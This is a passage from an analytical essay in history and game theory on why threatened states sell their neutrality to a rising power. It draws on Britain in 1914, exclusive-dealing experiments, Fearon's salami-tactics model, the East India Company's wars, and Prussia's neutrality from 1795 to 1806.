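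Grey did welcome one proposal. By his account in Hansard (1914), the record of debates in Parliament, he received a report that Germany might stay out of a war between Russia and Austria and not attack France if Britain remained neutral and kept France neutral too. Grey said at once that he was sure he could arrange it. The proposal came to nothing because it rested on a misunderstanding, but his answer suggests that he would have accepted neutrality if France had been safe.

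### Grey's case to Parliament

Grey (1914) gave the fullest public version of the forecast in the House of Commons on 3 August. He asked members to imagine France "beaten to her knees" and subordinate to a stronger power, with Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark falling under the same influence. He also answered the suggestion that Britain could save its strength and intervene at the end of the war. By then, he said, it would no longer be able to undo what had happened or stop a single power from dominating western Europe.

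Like Four in Polborn and Polborn's model, Britain had less reason to wait if the winner would come out stronger, and Grey evidently expected a victorious Germany to do so. He also expected, and told the House, that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. He was badly wrong, and the mistake made it easier for him to decide against neutrality.

Ramsay MacDonald, speaking for Labour opponents of the war, disputed the forecast itself. He said he and his friends would support the government if the country were in danger, but Grey had not persuaded him that it was. He could not believe that the war would remove France from European history, and he complained that Grey had said nothing about how powerful Russia might be afterwards.

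### Other reasons for Britain's refusal

Belgium mattered more to the decision to fight than to the refusal of 30 July, since Germany sent Belgium its demand only on the evening of 2 August. According to Hansard, Germany wanted free passage for its troops, promised in return to maintain Belgium's independence and possessions, and gave Belgium twelve hours to reply. Belgium refused, though the bargain was much the same as the one offered to Yu. Grey's argument for defending Belgium also rested partly on fear. He told the Commons that a small state that let an army through would lose its independence even if it kept all its territory, and that its neighbours would then lose theirs.

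Honour is harder to separate from fear as a motive for Britain's refusal. France had concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean, trusting Britain not to be hostile, and this left its northern coast undefended. Grey insisted Britain had made no binding promise to fight, but he thought it could not stand by while a German fleet bombarded that coast. He also said the disgrace of the bargain was a separate reason to reject it, and he might well have refused on that ground alone. But his reply to Germany put the danger to Britain first. Crowe had made the same argument about the danger in a secret paper, where he did not need to persuade the public.

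Party unity helps explain why the Cabinet came together behind Grey's policy, though not why Grey held it. At the end of July many Liberal ministers opposed entering the war, but only two eventually resigned. The Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, promised the government his party's full support, so ministers who brought it down could expect its replacement to fight anyway. That gave waverers a reason to stay in office and accept Grey's policy.

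A stronger rival explanation is that Britain wanted to keep Russia friendly. The introduction to the last volume of Gooch and Temperley's *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (1926) describes relations with Russia as the one problem that seriously worried the British government before the crisis. The two countries were quarrelling over Persia, and the government feared that a new Russian foreign minister might turn to Germany and upset the settlement in Asia. *Postponing the Evil Day*, a study of Grey's diplomacy, likewise treats British security in Europe and Asia as a single problem. This fits Grey's reason for declining the 1912 formula.

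But if the British government had chiefly wanted to please Russia, it could easily have declared its solidarity with Russia and France when the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, asked it to on 24 July. Britain declined, and five days later Grey told the French ambassador that Britain would not feel called upon to join even a war between Austria and Russia. The wish to please Russia could also be a form of the fear of being attacked next. In a note of 25 July Crowe asked what would happen to India and the Mediterranean if France and Russia won after Britain had stood aside. He expected Britain to be in danger from whichever side won without its help.

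Fear of a dominant Germany therefore explains most of Grey's refusal to sell British neutrality, though honour was a second reason and might have been enough for him. That fear explains less of the decision to go to war on 4 August. According to the introduction to Gooch and Temperley's volume, Grey largely agreed with an emotional appeal Crowe sent him at the end of July, but could not act on it because the Cabinet and the country were so divided. The German threat to Belgium did much to overcome that division. If Germany had left Belgium alone, Grey might have had to resign, and Britain might have stayed neutral, at least for a time, without getting anything in return.

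## Why foresight is not enough when many targets are approached

The last premise of the case for refusal is that refusing would change the outcome. Thebes and Britain could both believe this, but a target has much less reason to believe it when the buyer approaches many targets and does not need all of them. Each target may then foresee exactly what the buyer will do to it and still be better off selling its neutrality.

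### Five targets, three of whom must resist

Suppose a buyer offers five equally strong targets the same payment to stay neutral. If at least three refuse, they and the rival can stop the buyer. If fewer refuse, the buyer defeats the rival and later attacks all five, including any that took the payment. Every target knows this, but each must choose without seeing what the others do.

The fifth target's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four refuse, because the buyer already succeeds if fewer refuse and fails if more do. In those other cases, the fifth target gives up the payment without changing the outcome, and even a target that will eventually be attacked can benefit from the payment in the years before the attack.

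If each of the others refuses independently with probability q, the chance that exactly two refuse is 6q²(1 − q)². This chance peaks at 37.5%, when each is as likely to refuse as to sell, and is below 5% when q is 0.1 or 0.9.

A target gains by selling if the payment is worth more than its loss from the coalition's collapse multiplied by the chance that its own choice is pivotal, meaning that it decides whether the coalition survives. *Buying voters* (2024) gives the same condition for a committee member who is offered a bribe to support a harmful proposal. A payment worth a twentieth of what a target stands to lose is therefore enough if the target is fairly sure that the others will stand firm, since the coalition will probably survive without it, or fairly sure that they will sell, since the coalition is then probably lost anyway. A buyer can lower the price of each target by approaching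 more of them than it needs, because each is then less likely to be pivotal.

There are two stable outcomes, one in which all five targets sell and one in which exactly three refuse. Five refusals are not stable, since any one target could take the money and leave the other four to fight. When exactly three refuse, each of them is pivotal, so Gong Zhiqi's reason for the duke of Yu to hold out applies to each in full. But every target would rather be one of the two that sell, and they cannot work out by foresight which three should refuse.

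### Customers who sign away competition

Economists have studied a commercial version of this problem, in which an established seller pays customers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. The newcomer cannot cover its fixed costs unless enough customers remain free to buy from it. The seller corresponds to the rising power, the newcomer to its rival, and the customers to the targets.

Chicago critics of antitrust law argued that nobody would use such contracts just to shut out a competitor. Customers would demand compensation for the higher prices they would pay under a monopoly, and that would cost the seller more than the monopoly was worth. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley replied in 1991 that the seller need not compensate every customer and only has to sign enough of them to make entry unprofitable. Segal and Whinston extended the model in 2000 to sellers who treat customers differently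 or approach them one at a time. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley maintained in their response, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), that exclusion is normally too expensive and pays only under limited conditions.

Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, give an example with two customers, both of whom the newcomer needs. If the newcomer is kept out, the seller gains 450 points and each customer loses 335. Compensating both customers would take 670 points, more than the seller gains, but the seller has to sign only one of them, which takes 336 points.

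If the seller approaches the customers in turn, it can pay almost nothing. The first customer accepts a single point because it foresees that if it refuses, the seller will offer the second customer 336 points and the second will accept. Refusing would send the money to the second customer and still not let the newcomer in. Once the first customer has accepted, the seller doesn't need the second and offers it nothing.

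This depends on the seller being able to compensate a customer for its loss. A buyer that intends conquest usually cannot compensate a target. Suppose it approaches the five targets one at a time, everyone can see who has sold, and no payment makes up for being conquered. The first two will sell because they know the other three will refuse. Those three will refuse because a third sale would let the buyer win. Foresight does protect the targets in this case. To overcome it, the buyer must either find targets it can compensate, perhaps because they would lose only some trade or influence, or hide from the targets who has already sold.

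### A large promise that costs almost nothing

A buyer can spend less if it can make each target's payment depend on what the others do. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes three neighbours who jointly own a green area and vote on whether to sell it to a developer for a very low price. Two votes are enough to approve the sale, which would harm each neighbour by an amount L. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus L if that vote is decisive.

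If the other two neighbours vote the same way, each neighbour's own vote changes nothing, and she may as well take the penny. If they split, her yes vote approves the sale, but the developer makes up her loss. All three therefore vote yes, and because no single vote is decisive, the developer gets the land for three pennies.

Talking beforehand does not help the neighbours, because each is better off voting yes whatever the others do. The method works for a committee of any size as long as the buyer does not need every vote. With five targets, the buyer could make the offer to only four, one more than the three it needs. If the developer can pay only a flat sum for each yes vote, guaranteeing a win costs about 2L instead of three pennies.

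Dal Bó assumes that the outsider will keep its promises, perhaps because it deals with many committees over the years and wants a good reputation. This assumption is hard to apply to war, because a target would have to believe that the buyer, having won because the target sold its neutrality, would then pay it the full value of its independence. A target that trusted the buyer that much would have little reason to fear being attacked next. The method is more plausible where the buyer wants commercial or political advantage and the targets will survive to collect payment.

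### When the targets can coordinate

Targets may give way even when they can act together. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) model one party offering contracts to several others, where anyone who turns down a contract does better the more people remain free. They find that the group gives way even when its members do not fail to coordinate.

If the buyer can approach each target only once, it proceeds in two phases. It first makes simultaneous offers to some of the targets, and the terms have to be good because a target that refuses would still be one of many free states. Once enough of them have signed, independence is worth less to the rest, so the buyer can approach those one by one on much worse terms, close to the least that any target could get by staying free.

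If the buyer can return to a target that has refused, the targets can sometimes hold it off, but they all give in eventually. The longest possible delay grows without limit as the targets become more patient. Even so, their overall payoff stays clearly below what it would have been had they all stayed free.

In the junta model, by contrast, Twenty could not recruit any of the four weaker players, because each was pivotal. Dal Bó's method also fails under a unanimity rule, because every yes vote is decisive and the developer has to compensate everyone. In both cases each player knows that its own consent will decide the outcome, so it has to weigh its whole loss against the payment. Four or five targets may be in that position when the balance is very close, but with thirty targets and some strength to spare, hardly any will be.

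### Exclusive contracts in the laboratory

Boone and colleagues tested the two-customer example on 198 students in Copenhagen. Each played 20 rounds in a fixed role, as seller or customer, with new partners every round. The instructions used neutral language. The payoffs assumed that a newcomer would enter if both customers refused, and no participant played that role.

| How the seller made its offers | Newcomer shut out | Average cost when it was | Cost in theory |
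| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same offer to both, at once | 53% | 286 | 0 to 450 |
| Different offers allowed, at once | 59% | 254 | 0 to 336 |
| One after the other, first offer public | 81% | 248 | 0 or 1 |
| One after the other, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | 0 or 1 |

Approaching customers in turn worked better than approaching them together, which is consistent with the theory of sequential offers. The freedom to make different offers had no significant effect by itself. Whether the second customer knew how much the first had been promised also made no significant difference.

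The theory was badly wrong about the price. First customers almost never accepted offers of 35 points or less, and sellers offered them between 182 and 186 points on average. Once the first customer had signed, the average offer to the second fell to about 6 points or less, so terms did drop sharply between early and late targets.

First customers had good reason to hold out for more than a point. The people after them were less predictable than the theory assumed, so a first customer's refusal was more likely to change the outcome. When a first customer refused in the public version, the seller signed the second only 51% of the time, because some sellers gambled on a low second offer and a quarter of the second customers who were offered more than their full loss still refused. A refusal therefore let the newcomer in 49% of the time and was worth about 164 points to the first customer (0.49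 × 335), close to what sellers were paying. In the secret version, the same calculation gives 191 points, and the average offer was 186.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, also studied one seller and two customers, and in some sessions let the customers tell each other what they intended to do before choosing. When the seller had to treat both customers alike, talking made exclusion less likely and led sellers to offer more. When the seller could favour one of them, exclusion became more likely again. So an unenforced promise to stand together helps when everyone is offered the same terms, but can fail when one party is offered better terms than the others.

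Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, reports on a comparison of human sellers with a computer that repeated offers humans had made in earlier sessions. Customers were more likely to shut out the newcomer when a person had chosen the offer, and Landeo suggests that they were returning a favour to someone who seemed to treat them fairly. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth participant to play the newcomer. Customers were better at refusing the seller's offers together when this person could send them messages.

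Smith (2011), in *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, varied the number of customers and found that it had no significant effect on exclusion. Raising the share of customers that the seller had to sign reduced exclusion, as did letting customers talk to each other. This fits the five-target example, where the danger comes less from the number of targets than from the buyer needing only three of them.

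None of these participants risked more than part of a day's earnings, and a seller could always afford to make up one customer's loss. The experiments are therefore better evidence about targets facing a loss of trade or influence than about targets facing conquest.

### The East India Company, 1790 to 1805

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army and territory, faced three large powers in southern and central India but never had to fight them all at once. The three were Mysore under Tipu Sultan, Hyderabad under its Nizam, and the Marathas, a confederacy of chiefs whose nominal head, the Peshwa, ruled from Poona.

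In 1790 Hyderabad and Poona joined the Company against Tipu as allies, not neutrals. The Company rewarded them well in 1792, when Tipu gave up about half his territory and the three victors shared it. Three years later the Marathas attacked Hyderabad and the Company stood aside. The defeated Nizam needed a protector, and in 1798 he agreed to keep Company troops in his country at his own expense. He helped the Company destroy Mysore in 1799 and received more land. But in 1800 he ceded his gains from both wars to the Company to pay for those troops, so the Company recovered its reward, as Duke Xian had recovered his jade.

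Nana Phadnavis, the Peshwa's chief minister, is supposed to have said after Tipu's death that Poona would be next. Writers usually repeat the remark without citing a letter or a witness, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. Even if it is genuine, he made it after Mysore fell, so it does not show that he saw the danger when he joined the Company in 1790. Poona's actions are better evidence. In 1792 the Marathas were content to leave Tipu weakened but on his throne. In 1799 they took little part in the war, and Poona turned down a share of Mysore because of the conditions attached, but by then its refusal made no difference to Tipu.

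Nana died in 1800, and the Maratha chiefs fought each other. In October 1802 one of them, Yashwantrao Holkar, defeated the combined armies of the Peshwa and a rival chief, Daulat Rao Sindhia, outside Poona. The Peshwa fled to the Company and in December accepted its troops and its control over his foreign relations. His terms were far worse than in 1790, as Genicot and Ray's model would predict, though a ruler who had just lost his capital would have struck a poor bargain anyway.

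Sindhia and Raghuji Bhonsle, the Maratha ruler of Nagpur, went to war with the Company in August 1803. Holkar stayed out, and by the end of the year the other two had made peace on the Company's terms. When the Company went to war with Holkar in April 1804, Sindhia and Bhonsle did not help him. Holkar drove a British force back to Agra and besieged Delhi, and his one important ally, the raja of Bharatpur, held his fortress against repeated assaults. Holkar eventually lost, but the war had become so expensive that the Company gave him lenient terms in December 1805.

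Holkar's success in 1804 suggests that he could have changed the result in 1803, which would make him a pivotal target. But he had other reasons to let Sindhia lose. Sindhia had fought him a year earlier, and the Peshwa had executed his brother. He does not seem to have stayed out because he thought resistance was hopeless, and the Company left him alone more than it bought him. Biographers of Holkar also tell of a letter in which Sindhia assured the Peshwa that they would take revenge on Holkar after the war. The letter is said to have reached Arthur Wellesley, the British general, who passed it on to Holkar. If the story is true, the Company won Holkar's neutrality by persuading him that his partners would attack him next. The case is good evidence that a buyer can defeat its opponents one at a time, but distrust among the Marathas explains it better than the arithmetic of pivotal targets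 does.

### What the targets can do about it

Making every offer public is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. When offers are public, targets can count how many of them are still free, which saves the last three in the example of five targets approached in turn. The rival can also make a counter-offer, as Athens did at Thebes. But a generous public offer to one target can convince the others that the cause is lost. In an earlier version of the communication experiment (Landeo and Spier 2008), secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the newcomer profitably. Publishing offers is also different from publishing decisions. Dal Bó's developer can pay for decisive votes only if she can see how each person voted, so a secret ballot would defeat her scheme, but states can rarely hide whether they have joined a war.

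A joint pledge does more if there is a penalty for breaking it. Dal Bó shows that voters who can make binding contracts with each other before the offers arrive can defeat the scheme by fining anyone who votes yes and giving the money to those who vote no. This takes money and someone to enforce the contract, and he suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose in legislatures. Even a modest penalty helps if it applies whatever the outcome. If each of the three neighbours loses an amount c by voting yes, through damage to its reputation for example, the developer has to spend at least the smaller of 3c and 2(L + c).

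Targets might instead agree to resist only if all of them do. No target would then sell its neutrality in the belief that the others will manage without it, because a single sale would end the resistance. But the buyer would have to win over only one target instead of three. Such a pledge suits a small group in which every member stands to lose everything, and it is dangerous if one member is far away or would accept little compensation.

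Past cooperation may also help. In an earlier version of their experiment, Boone and colleagues had everyone first play the game in which the seller must treat both customers alike. After that, approaching customers in turn increased exclusion only when the first offer was secret. The researchers suggest that customers who had done well by refusing together had come to expect others to refuse too.

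Giving each target more bargaining power is less promising. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2022), in *Collective Hold-Up*, model one party that bargains with the members of a group in turn. When that party is willing to pay a lot, giving the members more bargaining power causes delay and leaves them worse off.

Rewarding targets that refuse the buyer's offer addresses the problem most directly. If a target receives the reward whether or not the coalition succeeds, it is compensated for the payment it turns down. If the reward matches that payment, all five targets can refuse and none would gain by accepting the buyer's offer instead. The rival has the strongest motive to provide the reward, and Athens did something similar for Thebes. But a rival under threat may be poorer than the buyer, and targets have little reason to rely on its promises if it looks likely to lose. It does better to provide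 troops or money in advance, which the target can use to defend itself.

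## Short horizons: when the danger is seen but counts for little

A target can sell its neutrality because the attack is years away, even if it knows that its refusal would stop the buyer and that the buyer will attack it next. It has reason to refuse only if it gives the later loss enough weight today. The weight required depends on the payment, how much the target would lose by resisting now and how long the buyer is likely to wait.

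### How delay lowers the price

The following rule is only an illustration, but it puts these things together. A target sells if

payment + cost of fighting now ≥ q × δ^T × L

Here L is what the target would lose if conquered, and q is how much selling adds to the chance that the buyer will attack and beat it. T is the number of years until the attack, and δ is the target's discount factor. The cost of fighting now is on the left because the target avoids it by selling.

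If L is 100 and q is 0.5, the right-hand side comes to:

| Years until the attack | Patient target (δ = 0.95) | Impatient target (δ = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 29.9 | 5.4 |

The two targets ask for nearly the same payment when the attack is a year away. When it is ten years away, the impatient target asks for less than a fifth as much as the patient one, and it will stay neutral without payment if it would lose 6 by fighting now.

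So a buyer gains by leaving long gaps between its wars, because attacks in quick succession make the remaining targets more expensive to buy off. But the buyer discounts the future too. If its own δ is 0.8, a conquest ten years away is worth only about a tenth of its full value, so only a patient buyer will wait that long.

The buyer also cannot bind itself to wait. Jin destroyed Yu on the way home from Guo, with hardly any delay. A target has to estimate T from things the buyer cannot easily change, such as how long the buyer's army will need to recover and how much trouble the conquered land will cause.

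### Demands too small to fight over

The buyer may also never attack, and instead return every year with a slightly larger demand. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing a territory. In each period, the challenger announces a new division, and the defender accepts it or fights. War harms both states and permanently eliminates the loser. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period, so a concession now weakens the defender's position in the next. Both states know what a war would do to them and how a concession would change the odds.

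The defender compares fighting now with accepting the demand and fighting one period later. In the simplest version, p(x) = x, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Putting off a war that costs c by one period is worth c(1 − δ) to the defender. For each unit of territory it gives up, the defender loses the use of that unit this period and has worse odds from then on, a total loss of 1/(1 − δ). The gain from delay equals the loss from conceding when the concession is c(1 − δ)². The challenger demands that much, gets it, and demands the same again in the next period.

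Suppose that each state starts with half the territory and that war costs 0.5, where 1 is the value of holding everything for one period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, each concession is 0.5 × 0.25, or an eighth of the territory, and the defender loses everything in 4 periods. At δ = 0.8 each concession is 2% and the defender lasts 25 periods. At δ = 0.95 it lasts 400. In this version, patience delays the defender's elimination but doesn't prevent it. The defender can foresee its end from the first period, yet it would never gain by fighting over any single period's demand. Strategists call such a series of small demands salami tactics.

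The defender resists harder because territory is a source of power. If territory had no effect on the odds, the defender would give up a tenth of the total at once at δ = 0.8, five times as much as when territory does affect them, but the challenger could get nothing more after that.

The two states start out equal here, and the challenger wins only because the rules let it make take-it-or-leave-it demands. Fearon points out that other bargaining rules could produce a very different outcome when p(x) = x. His results are more general under offence dominance, where a small gain in territory greatly improves the odds of winning. A state that starts out clearly larger then eliminates the other, or nearly does, under almost any bargaining rules, because every concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

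Under defence dominance, territory has less effect on the odds, and the concessions stop at a stable division in which a more patient defender keeps more. If an extra 10% of the territory improves the odds by only 5 percentage points, and war again costs 0.5, the defender keeps 30% of the territory at δ = 0.8 and 45% at δ = 0.95 under Fearon's formula.

War breaks out in the model when the challenger would rather fight than live with the present division and the next concession cannot be small. Fearon's example is strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, where giving up a little land greatly reduces military strength. A patient enough defender will fight for such ground because it knows the challenger would use the advantage. The pass at Thermopylae was also such ground, and Thebes had helped Philip get it.

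Fearon's model has no third state that could sell its neutrality, and he warns that more states might bring more complicated coalitions. But the model does suggest when a rising power needs to buy neutrality. Most of the states that Jin annexed were probably too small for any large neighbour to fight over, whereas the fall of a major rival changes the balance all at once. The rising power cannot conquer such a rival gradually without giving it time to find allies, so it has more reason to buy the neutrality of the other states.

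### Why governments put off a distant threat

Fearon's defender knows exactly what is coming. Real governments are less sure, and David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that this makes waiting attractive. A government that confronts a rising power early accepts definite losses to prevent something that may never happen, and gives up the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, the Takshashila Institution's review of the book, reports Edelstein's view that the time horizons of rising and established powers often move in opposite directions. While the rising power is patient, established powers concentrate on short-term gains. When it becomes assertive, they start to think about the long term and try to contain it. A patient rising power that wants to buy neutrality thus tends to find its targets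 focused on the short term, which is when its offers work best.

One of Edelstein's cases is Europe in the 1920s. In a summary for Zeringue (2017), he says that Britain had to decide whether to constrain Germany at once or wait, and that it was too preoccupied with its economic troubles to deal with a threat that might appear later. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, understood that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term aims, and he tried to reassure other governments. They eased the pressure that the Treaty of Versailles had put on Germany. Edelstein thinks Stresemann's sincerity matters less than the fact that his signals made these governments comfortable with easing the pressure.

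The case shows that governments cooperated with a country that later attacked them, but it is weaker evidence that they cared little about the future. Germany under Stresemann might have stayed peaceful, and a British government that cared a great deal about the 1940s could still have thought the risk too small to justify a confrontation in 1925. Under the acceptance rule, a low q and a low δ can produce the same decision.

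The main objection to Edelstein's theory is that it gives no way to measure a leader's time horizon. Albert Wolf raises it in *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a largely admiring review for the Modern War Institute. Other researchers have used laboratory experiments, or stand-ins such as the length of a leader's term. The objection is serious because, without some such measure, a researcher may infer a short horizon from the cooperation it is supposed to explain. The Takshashila review raises a similar doubt about another case, the years after 1871, when Bismarck kept France isolated and offered to support its colonial ventures. France's internal weakness probably contributed to its feeble response to Germany, whatever its leaders thought about the future.

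Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, use formal models and the history of the 1930s to reach a conclusion close to Edelstein's. They treat resistance as a certain loss accepted now to avoid a larger but uncertain loss later. They find that states are more likely to delay resistance than to leave it to another state (buck-passing), and that doubts about a rising state's capabilities cause more trouble than doubts about its intentions. The difference between delay and buck-passing matters to a rising power trying to buy neutrality, because a target that is passing the buck needs the rival to keep fighting, while one that is delaying intends to fight later itself and may arm in the meantime.

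### A short tenure and a real emergency

In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein was asked about events since his book came out. He said he had no answer to one of the book's great questions, whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to a particular leader. The answer makes a large difference for a target deciding whether to sell its neutrality.

A leader who expects to leave office in three years may ignore an attack that is ten years away because a successor will have to face it. The state still loses everything, and its citizens would have been better off with a more patient leader. (Leaders may also gain privately from a deal, which is a separate problem.)

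A state in an emergency may make the same choice for a good reason. Suppose a target has a discount factor of 0.95 but also runs a 15% risk each year that some other enemy will destroy it. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, so it behaves almost exactly like the impatient target in the table. It would value the loss ten years away at about 6 instead of 30. Neither a new leader nor more foresight would change this. Britain faced a milder version of this problem at the end of the nineteenth century, when it gave way to the United States in the Americas. The Takshashila review notes that Germany was by then the more pressing threat, and that Britain saw some benefit in American dominance because it kept other European powers out.

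A buyer can exploit either kind of short horizon. But neutrality bought during an emergency becomes less secure once the emergency passes, because the target then has a long future to consider again.

### Prussia's decade of neutrality

Prussia sold its neutrality to France in 1795 and kept to the bargain for more than ten years. It had joined Austria in war against revolutionary France in 1792. By early 1795 the French had overrun the Netherlands. Simms (1997), in *Problem areas of Prussian policy and politics*, attributes Prussia's withdrawal to the war's diminishing returns. In the Peace of Basel, signed on 5 April 1795, Prussia agreed to stay neutral, and left the fighting mainly to Britain, Austria and Russia. France secretly promised that if it kept Prussia's lands west of the Rhine, Prussia would get others to the east. Hagemann (2015), in *The Defeat of 1806 and Its Aftermath*, notes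 that much of northern and central Germany escaped war for a decade as a result.

According to Dwyer, a historian of Prussian policy in these years, the French revolutionary governments mostly respected the neutrality of northern Germany, but Napoleon was prepared to strike at Britain wherever he could. In 1803 his troops occupied Hanover, a north German state whose ruler was also the king of Britain. Prussia was supposed to protect the region but did nothing.

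In the summer of 1805, as a new war with Austria and Russia approached, Napoleon offered Hanover to Prussia in return for an alliance. King Frederick William III did not accept. On 3 October French troops marched through Ansbach, a Prussian territory, on their way to fight the Austrians. A month later Frederick William signed a treaty with Russia at Potsdam. According to Rickard's *Treaty of Potsdam, 3 November 1805*, the king promised to send the coalition 180,000 men if Napoleon had still not agreed to peace four weeks after a Prussian envoy left Berlin. The envoy, Christian von Haugwitz, reached Napoleon's headquarters in late November. Napoleon guessed why he had come and gave him no chance to deliver his demands. On 2 December Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz.

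Haugwitz abandoned his mission and on 15 December signed an alliance with France. Prussia was to give up territory, including Ansbach, and receive Hanover. In February 1806 Napoleon replaced this agreement with a harsher one, which required Prussia to annex Hanover at once and close its rivers to British trade. The king tried to delay but ratified it on 24 February. Rickard (2012), in *Convention of Schönbrünn or Vienna, 15 December 1805*, observes that the new treaty left Prussia diplomatically isolated. By April, according to a royal message in Hansard, Britain had withdrawn its ministers from Berlin and was retaliating against Prussian shipping.

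Besides buying Prussia's compliance, the payment turned Britain from a possible ally of Prussia into an enemy, because Hanover belonged to the British king. Napoleon had not even decided to give Hanover up. The older history *NAPOLEON 10 THE THIRD COALITION II* quotes a letter of 4 February in which he told his foreign minister, Talleyrand, that if Charles James Fox was now at the British Foreign Office, Prussia could have Hanover only as part of a general settlement. Fox was known to favour peace, and Napoleon wanted to keep Hanover available for a deal with him.

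In August 1806 the Prussian government learned that Napoleon had offered Hanover back to Britain. Prussia mobilised, then declared war on 9 October. Five days later Napoleon destroyed its main armies at Jena and Auerstedt, and Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace treaty of 1807.

### Impatience, greed, money or fear

Prussia's peace with France in 1795 was reasonable without any unusual disregard for the future. It brought immediate relief from a war that was going badly, and France did not crush Prussia until eleven and a half years later. Even a patient government, with an annual discount factor of 0.95, would have counted a loss that far away at only 55% of its full size. Nobody in 1795 could know that Bonaparte would take over France.

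Impatience explains even less in the autumn of 1805, when waiting did the most harm. After the march through Ansbach the danger was perhaps a year away, and patient and impatient states give almost the same weight to a danger that close. The king also had little reason to expect a short reign, since he was 35 and held a hereditary throne. He reigned until 1840.

Prussia wanted Hanover, but greed alone does not explain when it accepted Napoleon's offer. Many have stressed greed: Fox accused the Prussians of combining servility with rapacity, and German History in Documents and Images, an online collection, lists the king's territorial ambitions in Germany among his motives for the war of 1806. Yet Prussia passed up Hanover in the summer of 1805, when its help was worth most to Napoleon and it could have bargained for good terms. It accepted the same prize in December, when the military situation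 had changed and it could no longer bargain.

The evidence that money drove Prussian policy is mixed. The cost of the war weighed on Prussia in 1795, and Weapons and Warfare's *Prussian Guard sharpen swords on the steps of the French embassy* reports that Prussia stood its army down after Austerlitz to save money, which left it poorly placed to resist the harsher terms of February 1806. But the old biography *The Life of Napoleon I* says that in 1804 Prussia had 248,000 of the best-trained troops in Europe and more revenue than Frederick the Great had enjoyed. The historian Christopher Clark, reviewing Simms's book on Prussian policy in Times Higher Education (*Savagery in the corridors of power*, 1997), reports that ministers were surprisingly indifferent to the economic effects of their foreign policy and did little about warnings that a confrontation with Britain would hurt the farm economy.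 Lack of money may have hastened the peace of 1795 and the climbdown of early 1806, but it does not explain Prussia's policy in the decade between.

Fear of France explains more of Prussia's decision to sign. Broers and Dwyer (2022), in *Prussian Foreign Policy and War Aims, 1790–1815*, describe Prussia as the weakest of the major states with ambitions in central Europe. It had less than a third of France's population, and its scattered lands were mostly flat and impossible to defend. After Austerlitz it would have faced a victorious army with little help from anyone. The likely losses from fighting at that moment were so great that, under the acceptance rule, Prussia should have signed even if it had expected an attack within a year or two.

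Fear also fits the decision to fight ten months later, but an explanation that covers both submission and war must show why one gave way to the other. France was no less dangerous by August. But the Prussian government had learned from the offer to Britain that Napoleon would take back what he had given Prussia whenever it suited him, and the king came to believe that Napoleon meant to destroy him. He could no longer expect many years of peace from waiting. Hagemann gives more weight to honour, since the king saw no other "honorable" course. The two motives are hard to separate, because the king's letter to Napoleon of 26 September asked for terms that would respect the honour of other peoples and also end a "fever of fear and expectation".

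None of this fully explains November 1805, when Prussia had the best chance it would get. The 180,000 men it promised at Potsdam were about twice as many as the Austrians and Russians had at Austerlitz, so Prussia may well have been a pivotal target, though it might not have fielded that many. Fear of France should have pushed it to join while the coalition still held. Clark's review describes ministers who competed for the favour of a weak and indecisive king. Johann Wilhelm Lombard, one of the king's closest advisers, wrote that the king had long known he would have to fight, but had let himself believe that some catastrophe independent of his own decisions would settle the matter. Lombard had helped to make the policy and had reason to blame the king's character for it. Still, his account fits the terms agreed at Potsdam, which gave Napoleon several more weeks to win the war before Prussia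 had to decide. When the king did fight, Austria was out of the war and the Russian army was too far away to help him at Jena.

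## Domestic politics: when those who decide are not those who lose

Some people in a government can take the payment now and leave others to suffer the attack later. The arithmetic of delay leaves out this possibility because it treats the target as one person. When it happens, the fourth premise of the case for refusing, that those who decide are those who would lose, fails even if the whole government can see the attack coming.

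A minister may take money that he can carry abroad, or a reward like the one Zhi Guo wanted to offer the advisers of Han and Wei. A general may expect the buyer to promote him. At the battle of Plassey in 1757, Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the army of Bengal, kept his troops out of the fight against the East India Company, and the Company made him ruler of Bengal. It replaced him three years later, so a promise to an individual can be as unreliable as a promise to a state. A ruler who fears someone at home more than he fears the buyer may resist feebly without receiving anything.

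### Governments that see the threat and respond weakly

In *Unanswered Threats*, a 2004 article he expanded into a 2006 book, the political scientist Randall Schweller studies countries that respond to a dangerous power too weakly or too late, which he calls underbalancing. His definition, quoted in a review by Resnick (2007), covers more than failures of foresight. Some threatened countries fail to recognise the danger, but more typically they do not react to it, and more typically still they respond in "paltry and imprudent ways".

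Schweller's explanation rests on four features of the threatened country. Elite consensus means that policymakers agree that a threat exists, and agree on its nature and how to meet it. Elite cohesion means that they have no lasting factional splits. These two features affect whether a government wants to resist. Social cohesion is how strongly a country's people are tied to its institutions, and vulnerability is how likely the government or the whole regime is to lose power. These affect whether a willing government can raise the taxes and soldiers it needs. A weak government may not dare to ask a divided public for sacrifices, because domestic opponents could use the resentment to remove it long before a foreign army could.

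Schweller tests the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, on France from 1877 to 1913, and on Paraguay's war with Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s. France in the 1930s had all four weaknesses. Most of its governments lasted less than a year. In February 1934, right-wing leagues rioted near parliament and the prime minister resigned. The left-wing parties, including the Communists, responded by forming an alliance, the Popular Front.

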